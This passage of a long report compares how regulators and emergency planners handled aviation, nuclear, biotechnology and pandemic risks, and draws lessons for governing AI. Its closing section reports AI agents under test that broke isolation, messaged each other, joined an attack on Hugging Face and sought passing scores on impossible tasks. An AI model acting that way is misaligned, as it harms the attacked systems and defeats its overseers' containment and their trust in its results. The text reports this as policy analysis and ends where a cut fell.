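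Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, so pilots also report mistakes that ended safely. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. In 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots at every airline. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the FAA normally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

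Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died worldwide for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation account for part of this nearly fortyfold improvement. Regulators and investigators also had favourable conditions. Each crash killed a few hundred people at most and left wreckage and recordings to study, and they could check whether a remedy worked across millions of flights a year.

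### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 40 FAA staff supervised about 1,500 of these employees, who remained on Boeing's payroll.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so the low risk calculated for two independent sensors failing together did not apply. When a sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

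Boeing first told the FAA that its MCAS software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not update the safety assessment it had given the agency. Good Morning America quotes congressional investigators as saying that Boeing also failed to classify the software as critical to safety, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

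The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not a neutral source, but it drew on about 600,000 pages of records. It found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The FAA's head accepted that the certification system could improve but denied that it was broken. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were the problem if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

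The danger arose when the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design needed attention. Boeing was under pressure to deliver aircraft quickly, so it had good reason to describe a new system as a minor change. Delegation alone cannot explain the failure, because the FAA delegated work throughout the decades in which flying became safer.

The FAA was also slow to use its power to stop flights. In December 2018, after the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the FAA followed two days later, then kept it grounded for 20 months. Having several national regulators helped because one could ground the aircraft before another was ready to.

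### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and the radiation is not known to have killed anyone. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977. The operators there recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

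The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring better control rooms, more simulator training and stronger emergency plans. It also stationed inspectors at every plant. The power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share reports of mishaps, because they realised that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. The average number of significant safety events per American reactor fell from about 2.4 in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997. The industry's self-regulation had a strong regulator behind it, unlike the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026.

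Japan learned less from that accident. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1975. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but TEPCO did not give NISA this figure until four days before the disaster.

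The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* called the accident "manmade". After 900 hours of hearings, the parliamentary commission concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In 1993, for example, government safety advisers had asked the power companies to write the justification for not preparing for a long loss of electricity.

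NISA had known since at least 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but it did not insist that TEPCO act. The FAA, by contrast, might have demanded changes if it had had better information about MCAS. NISA needed independence more than information, and in 2012 Japan replaced it with an authority outside the ministry. In 2024 the new authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart.

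### Did strict nuclear rules do more harm than good?

American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and critics blame regulation. After Three Mile Island the NRC changed its requirements for reactors that were already half built, so companies had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans while they did it. Power companies also burned more coal because they built fewer reactors, and the extra air pollution killed people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that by replacing fossil fuels, nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide.

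Japan's shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima provides more direct evidence. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell and two co-authors estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities by 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

However, regulation only partly explained the rising costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as supervising workers. New orders had also collapsed before the accident, from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected. Existing American reactors still improved under stricter rules, from less than 60 percent of their potential output in the 1970s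 to about 90 percent now.

The best-supported finding is that changing rules mid-project is expensive. This is a difficulty for starting with modest AI laws and tightening them later, though a developer can usually alter a model's safeguards more cheaply than a power company can rebuild a reactor. People also rarely blame regulators for the less visible harms of strict rules, such as patients missing out on a treatment because a limit on AI delayed it, so regulators may give those harms too little weight.

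### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own research before any regulator asked them to. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

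In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. The first involved giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second involved inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The eleven signatories included the two men who had pioneered the recombinant DNA technique.

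Some biologists thought such caution could lead to more deaths than it prevented. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at a 1973 meeting that "it behooves us to accept some risk" in the effort to control cancer, even if a few people died.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted two principles: scientists should plan containment as part of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants defined four levels of physical containment and recommended using weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much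 of the research, turned these recommendations into conditions for its grants. The NIH relaxed the conditions as experiments showed that the hazards were smaller than many had feared.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. It lasted only a few months and affected few laboratories, and anyone who broke it would have risked their grants and reputation. Hardly any industry existed yet to object, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened about 14 months after the conference. AI companies, by contrast, already earn billions from the technology they would have to pause.

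### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. H5N1 did not spread easily between people, but it had killed an estimated 60 percent of those known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

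Supporters of this work say it shows which mutations to watch for in nature and helps scientists prepare vaccines. Opponents say the same mutations may never arise in nature, while an escaped pathogen could start a pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026), and they split evenly on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

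Regulators have very little data on the risk that experiments to make flu viruses more transmissible will start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, so a regulator could justify almost any policy by choosing between them.

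In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more infectious or harmful. The pause followed accidents at federal laboratories that were unrelated to these experiments. Officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions telling them which projects the pause might affect. In 2017, a new policy allowed funding again if a panel in the health department reviewed the most dangerous proposals.

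By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to that panel, GAO found. The researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth did not get funding. Few projects may have been dangerous enough to qualify, but GAO had found in 2023 that the policy was unclear and had gaps that could let risky work escape review. NIH decided, for instance, that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 policy covered a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China in which researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Critics still dispute that decision.

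The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to begin in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. The government missed its September deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay.

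The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and are meant or likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist vaccines. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body has to review it first. Researchers who unexpectedly create something covered by the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal funding for up to five years.

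Agencies were due to publish detailed rules in November, and the suspension continues until the rules and the review body are in place. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said the policy's broad definitions could impede the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

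The policy shares a weakness with aircraft certification, because researchers decide whether their own project might be dangerous. Their institution and the funding agency check the answer, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects declared safe. Even at that maximum rate, a project wrongly declared safe would have a 75 percent chance of avoiding an audit.

A funding ban also cannot stop work that the government does not fund. The policy itself states that stopping all such research would take a new law. According to a 2023 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Private laboratories must register if they hold certain listed pathogens, but many other rules apply only to institutions that take federal money.

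Learning from laboratory accidents is also harder than learning from aviation accidents, because no single organisation collects reports from every American laboratory. In August 2026, NIH proposed a new safety policy that would cover all hazardous biological research at the institutions it funds and require them to report any escape that could endanger the local community. But the worst accident may leave no clear evidence of its cause. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research, though one of its eight experts was convinced that Covid-19 did. Millions of people died in that pandemic, and regulators still do not know whether it came from a laboratory.

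### What AI regulators have and what they lack

| Activity | Could the regulator see the hazard? | Could it stop the activity? | Were accidents small enough to learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Mostly, but it missed changes to MCAS | Yes, within days | Yes |
| American reactors after 1979 | Yes, with inspectors at every plant | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese reactors before 2011 | Partly, but it did not act on what it knew | In principle | Yes, but it learned little from those abroad |
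| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Yes, with scientists' help | Yes, where it paid for the work | Feared accidents did not happen |
| Enhanced pathogens | Only if researchers recognise and declare it | Only where it pays for the work | Small ones, but not a pandemic |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Partly, through tests and companies' reports | The EU can order a model off its market; California and New York can mainly fine | So far, but not a permanent loss of control |

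AI regulators have far fewer people than nuclear regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has employed close to 3,000 people in recent years, about 30 for each of the country's 94 reactors. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 people when its powers took effect. Governments could fix this by funding more staff, although they would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

Even with more staff, regulators could not apply the methods that made aircraft safe to AI. Engineers can calculate an airliner's chance of catastrophic failure from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody can do this for an AI model, which has no such separate parts. A second copy of a model is also a less reliable check than a second sensor, because both copies may have the same flaw. Aircraft regulators could have learned about Boeing's MCAS flight-control software by asking the company the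 right questions, but an AI developer might not know what its model would do, even if it answered every question honestly.

AI regulators also have less power to stop a project, since none of the laws in the EU, California or New York requires developers to get permission before training. Once people have downloaded a model, withdrawing it is harder than grounding an aircraft.

AI regulators are best placed to learn from small accidents, such as the escapes from test environments that AI companies have already disclosed. But the European and American AI laws do not create an independent investigator with a right to the companies' records, or a protected way for engineers at one company to warn those at another. The crash near Washington and the accident at Three Mile Island both followed near misses that others had experienced. Governments could create both the investigator and the warning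 channel now, without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.

Pathogen research is the closest precedent for a loss of control over AI, because the harm from a single accident could spread around the world and experts cannot agree on how likely one is. After reviewing risky pathogen experiments case by case for more than a decade, the US government decided to stop funding the most dangerous ones. It needed no new law because it controlled the grants. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop the most dangerous AI work would need legal power over work it does not fund. The United States still lacks that power over much of the country's pathogen research.

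## What happened when governments' worst-case plans were tested

If treaties and regulators fail to prevent a catastrophe, governments have to rely on their emergency plans. Their most elaborate plans were for a nuclear war, which never came. But terrorist attacks, a pandemic and a nuclear accident tested parts of those plans, as well as plans for other emergencies.

### Governing after a nuclear war

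*Raven Rock* (2017), by the journalist Garrett Graff, describes how the US government prepared from the 1950s onward to keep governing after a Soviet attack. The book is named after a bunker inside a Pennsylvania mountain that has served as a backup Pentagon since 1953.

| Preparation | Purpose | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Bunkers | Keep leaders and their staff alive | Military commanders go to Raven Rock, civilian officials to Mount Weather in Virginia, and Congress to a shelter at the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia |
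| Line of succession | Ensure there is a lawful president | Power passes to the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore, then the cabinet; one cabinet member stays away when the others gather |
| Airborne command posts | Keep control of nuclear weapons | From 1961 to 1990, a plane with a general on board was always in the air, ready to take over if an attack destroyed headquarters |
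| Draft emergency orders | Provide legal authority to act | The president signs documents that officials have already written |
| Civil defence | Protect the public | People go to fallout shelters or leave likely targets |

The plans were very detailed. The Federal Reserve kept billions of dollars in cash in a Virginia bunker so that banks could reopen, and the Post Office prepared change-of-address cards for people who had fled their homes.

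The government did much less to protect the public. President Kennedy's administration marked basements as fallout shelters and stocked them with water and crackers, but Congress never funded enough places for everyone. Switzerland required shelters in new buildings and now has about nine million places, roughly one for each resident. These could protect people from radioactive dust but not from a direct hit. In 1980, the British government published a booklet advising households to build a refuge from old doors and bags of earth. Two years later, ministers called off a national civil defence exercise because many local councils refused to take part.

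Lesser emergencies exposed some faults. In November 1979, a training simulation of a Soviet attack got into the live American warning system, and President Carter's airborne command post took off without him. After a gunman wounded President Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although three people came before him in the line of succession. The mistakes did little harm, but in a real attack there might have been no time to correct them.

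### 11 September 2001

The first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. According to the 9/11 Commission, the White House asked the Pentagon to begin continuity-of-government measures at 9:59, after another airliner had hit the Pentagon. The request came 73 minutes after the first attack, whereas a missile from a submarine near the coast could have reached Washington in about 15 minutes.

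The plans did keep the country's leaders alive and in separate places. Vice President Cheney went to a shelter under the White House, while President Bush flew from Florida to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska. Helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather, and the deputy defence secretary went to Raven Rock.

Communications worked badly. The line between Bush's plane and the White House shelter kept cutting out. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Cheney passed on permission to shoot down hijacked airliners, but the last one had crashed at 10:03. Air defence commanders did not give the order to the fighter pilots already over Washington, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Cheney wrongly believed that these pilots had received it. Pilots from another base later took off with permission to fire that had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of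 command, and senior commanders did not know about them.

Most members of Congress had no instructions about where to go. The government had given up the Greenbrier shelter after *The Washington Post* revealed its existence in 1992, because it had relied largely on secrecy for protection. Some leaders also refused to follow the plan. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld stayed at the burning Pentagon, and Bush insisted on returning to Washington that evening. The public expects to see its leaders in a crisis, but planners had assumed that leaders would want to hide.

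After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration kept about 100 senior officials at a time working in bunkers outside Washington. When the *Washington Post* reported this in March 2002, several leaders of Congress said nobody had told them. The attacks were a much easier test than a nuclear war would have been, because nearly all the government survived and no successor had to take over.

### Cygnus and Alice

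In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of a flu pandemic. In the scenario, the virus infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* judged the country's command structures sound but its plans and capabilities insufficient for a severe pandemic.

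Ministers and officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19. The board reported to a committee of ministers that had met in February 2017 and never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

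When Covid-19 arrived, Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* They included expanding social care and checking that protective masks fitted staff. But the exercise did lead ministers to draft the emergency legislation behind the Coronavirus Bill, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to 'breaking point' by pandemic*. Parliament passed the bill within a week in March 2020.

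A smaller exercise in February 2016, Exercise Alice, came closer to the real danger. It simulated an outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants agreed on 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could produce in large numbers, comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation, and preparing a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS the year before. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and did not complete some of them, including the briefing. The association that represents English local councils first heard of Alice in 2022.

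Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza and paid too little attention to stopping a disease from spreading. The government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Testing and contact tracing could handle only a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease, and England's four special treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Nobody had rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. Hallett also blamed advisers who tended to think alike and a confusing division of responsibility among different bodies. She recommended that each of the UK's governments put a single cabinet-level committee, led by the head of that government or their deputy, in charge of preparing for such emergencies.

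### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise came too late for anyone to do much about its findings. In August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu virus from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

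HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that federal plans put HHS in charge of the response to a pandemic, but that it had no way to assign tasks to other departments. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could do so after a hurricane under the Stafford Act, a disaster law, but participants in the exercise were unsure whether that law covered a pandemic. HHS also estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and equipment, and it did not have the money. The United States could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and other countries would be trying to buy the same supplies.

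Much of this came true within months. HHS finished its report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency funding more than six weeks after that case. President Trump invoked the Stafford Act on 13 March, and FEMA took over coordination a few days later. HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. Five months was too short to build mask factories, but officials could have decided within a few weeks who would be in charge.

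### Did the best-prepared countries lose fewer people?

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the UK second. Both then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

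At first, countries with higher scores on the index tended to report more deaths rather than fewer. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between scores and deaths reported up to July 2020. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.) Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation changed over time in the larger EU countries and the UK. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

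Countries with good laboratories also count more of their Covid-19 deaths, and richer countries have more old people, whom the disease is much more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths, the number above what would normally have occurred, by the number it would have had if Covid-19 had killed people in each age group at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many excess deaths as its age structure would suggest.

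This reversed the result. After an adjustment for national income, a score ten points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.4 lower, where the world average was 1.8. But the finding did not hold when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers had helped to produce the index.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that islands were one reason for the conflicting results. Islands averaged 59 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, and their index scores made no difference. Many had closed their borders. In other countries, a score ten points higher was associated with about 27% fewer deaths, even after allowing for income and corruption.

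The index may partly measure how well a country works in general. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the expected relationship across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about 58 on average and emerging ones 47, so comparing all the countries together largely meant comparing richer with poorer ones. A moderate effect is also easy to miss in the two smaller groups.

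Ledesma and colleagues' simpler correlations, which do not adjust for income, give some support to this view. The death ratio had a correlation of −0.23 with having a national plan for health emergencies, −0.12 with rehearsing it (which could easily be chance), and −0.60 with government effectiveness.

NTI's *Risky Business* defended the index by pointing out that the American score of 83.5 had never meant the country was ready. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. NTI also argued that capacity is useless if leaders do not use it. This is reasonable, and Britain is an example. Hallett's second report, in November 2025, cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. But the defence also means that a high score cannot reassure anyone who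 does not know how the country's leaders will behave.

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether this failure shows that the indices are invalid. An index can correctly list a country's laboratories and plans and still fail to predict deaths, because deaths also depend on many other things. Such an index is still useful for identifying what a country needs to fix, but less useful for ranking countries by how safe they are.

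### After SARS and MERS

South Korea and Taiwan had already learned from coronavirus outbreaks at home. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000. The country then built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. In February 2020, when South Korea had fewer than 20 known Covid-19 cases, it approved a company's test under an emergency procedure created after MERS.

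Taiwan had suffered badly from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003. In 2020, as Hallett describes, it restricted travel early and quickly traced and quarantined people who might have met an infected person. By the end of that year, Taiwan had reported seven Covid-19 deaths and South Korea about 900, while the UK, with about 30 percent more people than South Korea, had reported more than 70,000.

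British officials had seen the same warnings. In June 2003, after the UK's only confirmed SARS case, Exercise Shipshape showed the need for contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Hallett thinks the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 then gave the country a false sense of security. People had died in earlier outbreaks in South Korea and Taiwan, and the governments there paid for laboratories and staff as well as writing new plans.

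Experience of an earlier outbreak is not enough to keep a government prepared. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, mostly around Toronto, the province of Ontario stockpiled about 55 million protective masks, then let most of them expire. Better plans also do not fully explain why Taiwan and South Korea fared better, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed.

### Fukushima

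Japan had plans for a nuclear accident, but the disaster of March 2011 overwhelmed them within hours. Officials were supposed to direct the response from an off-site centre five kilometres from the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and many of the staff assigned there could not reach it. The building also lacked filters to keep out radioactive dust, although government auditors had called for them in 2009. The staff abandoned it four days after the earthquake.

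The prime minister's office took over many decisions. On the first evening, it ordered everyone within three kilometres of the plant to leave. It extended the zone to ten kilometres before dawn and to 20 the next evening, twice the distance that local plans covered. Some people had to move several times, and some went to places with more radiation than the ones they had left. The government had a computer system for forecasting where radiation would spread but did not give residents the forecasts in time. Investigators later disagreed about whether the forecasts were accurate enough to use.

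The Fukushima evacuation was deadly for frail people. Japan's parliamentary commission counted 60 deaths by the end of March among patients from hospitals and nursing homes within 20 kilometres of the plant. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that residents of five nursing homes died at 2.7 times the previous rate in the year after the earthquake. Many would probably have been safer staying indoors until proper transport and a hospital bed were ready, but they would have needed staff and supplies while they waited.

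One precaution at the plant worked well. TEPCO had built an earthquake-resistant control building at Fukushima Daiichi, with its own power supply and air filters, after an earthquake in 2007 damaged the emergency office at another of its nuclear plants. The building opened eight months before the disaster. The plant's manager and his staff ran the response from there, and without it they might have had to leave the reactors unattended.

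### The year 2000 repairs

A successful plan can be as hard to judge as a failed one. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs and contingency plans, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy had started late and spent much less but also had few problems. Defenders replied that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Neither side could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

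The evidence about individual systems is better. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car factories as a test, the security system locked the doors and nobody could get out. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome. The date fault was therefore real and some of the repairs were necessary, but nobody can say how much less the world could safely have spent.

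### When emergency powers do the damage

A government can also misuse a plan or keep its emergency powers after the danger has passed. Nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, and 99 governments declared one during the first wave of Covid-19.

The American draft orders are particularly hard to check. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that nobody has ever leaked or declassified one of these "presidential emergency action documents". According to the Brennan Center, officials began writing them under President Eisenhower in case of a nuclear attack, and later administrations extended them to other kinds of emergency. Early versions would have let the president detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court.

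Records from the George W. Bush administration show that there were 56 of the orders by 2008. At least one apparently still concerned habeas corpus. Others would have used a wartime law on "wire communication" that a president might now apply to the internet. The Bush library released about 500 pages on the orders but withheld 6,000. The Brennan Center found no sign that officials had consulted Congress. Presidents may have had good reason to hide the location of a bunker, but the reason for keeping the legal limits on detention secret is less clear, since an enemy gains little by knowing them.

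Written rules do not always restrain governments. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Christian Bjørnskov, Stefan Voigt and Mahdi Khesali, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. *Autocratization by Decree*, by Lührmann and Rooney (2020), studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The state of emergency may not account for all of this difference, because a war or an economic collapse can both cause an emergency and weaken a democracy.

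Giving governments extra emergency powers may not save lives. Economists compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, especially the power to suspend basic rights. However, this was true whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. Countries with such constitutions may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons. Even so, the result doesn't support the assumption that leaders with fewer restraints respond better.

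Time limits help only if governments cannot easily get around them. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. That law lapsed in June, but his government went on declaring emergencies, and in 2022 it cited the war in Ukraine instead of the pandemic. British ministers avoided the Civil Contingencies Act and its seven-day limit, and imposed most lockdown rules under an older public health law with weaker checks.

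Officials may misunderstand a law even if it was drafted in advance. The Coronavirus Act gave police powers over people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under it and found that all were wrong, usually because there was no evidence that the person charged might be infectious.

### Which features made plans useful

The most useful preparations were already in place and could help in several kinds of emergency. South Korea's laboratories could test for a virus nobody had seen before, and TEPCO's control building would have been valuable after almost any accident. British planners had thought hard about influenza, but much of what they wrote was of little use against a different disease.

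Someone also needs the authority and money to act on the first day. HHS had responsibility but neither authority nor money, whereas South Korean officials had a legal procedure for approving tests quickly. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Cheney gave an order, but the people who had to carry it out either did not receive it or got their instructions from someone else. A plan therefore has to cover how orders reach the people who carry them out, and what those people should do if communications fail.

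Exercises identified many of the right problems, sometimes years in advance, but they led to improvements only when a named person had to fix each fault and somebody checked that it was fixed. Exercise Alice produced 12 actions with no owners, and the board set up after Exercise Cygnus reassured a minister during a period when it was not meeting. A government could publish the list of faults with a deadline for each, so that its legislature could ask why some had not been fixed. It would have to keep a few details secret, but British local councils might have planned for quarantine if they had known about Exercise Alice.

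The plans for nuclear war cannot be judged in this way. If the event never happens, an excellent plan and a worthless one leave the same record. The bunkers and airborne command posts may have helped prevent a war by convincing Soviet leaders that the Americans could still retaliate after a surprise attack, or the Soviet Union may never have intended to attack. Historians can look for evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, but they cannot test what would have happened without the bunkers.

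One real event is not a complete test either, because a good plan can fail through bad luck or poor leadership. Officials can still test parts of a plan by checking how long it takes to reach a decision-maker at three in the morning without warning, how many samples the country's laboratories can process in a week, or whether a backup centre works when the power is off. No government has yet used an AI emergency plan against an escaped system, but officials can test these plans in the same way. Although a bad result would show that a plan is likely to fail, a good one would rule out only some causes of failure and could not show how the plan would perform against a system more capable than anything in the exercise.

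## Could a government stop an AI system in an emergency?

Plans for an AI emergency assume that someone can switch the system off. The best evidence on this so far comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two companies detected and contained the attack themselves, and most of the US government's involvement came afterwards.

### The July 2026 break-in

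To measure how well its models could break into computer systems, OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards and put them in a closed test environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been working on tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

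OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

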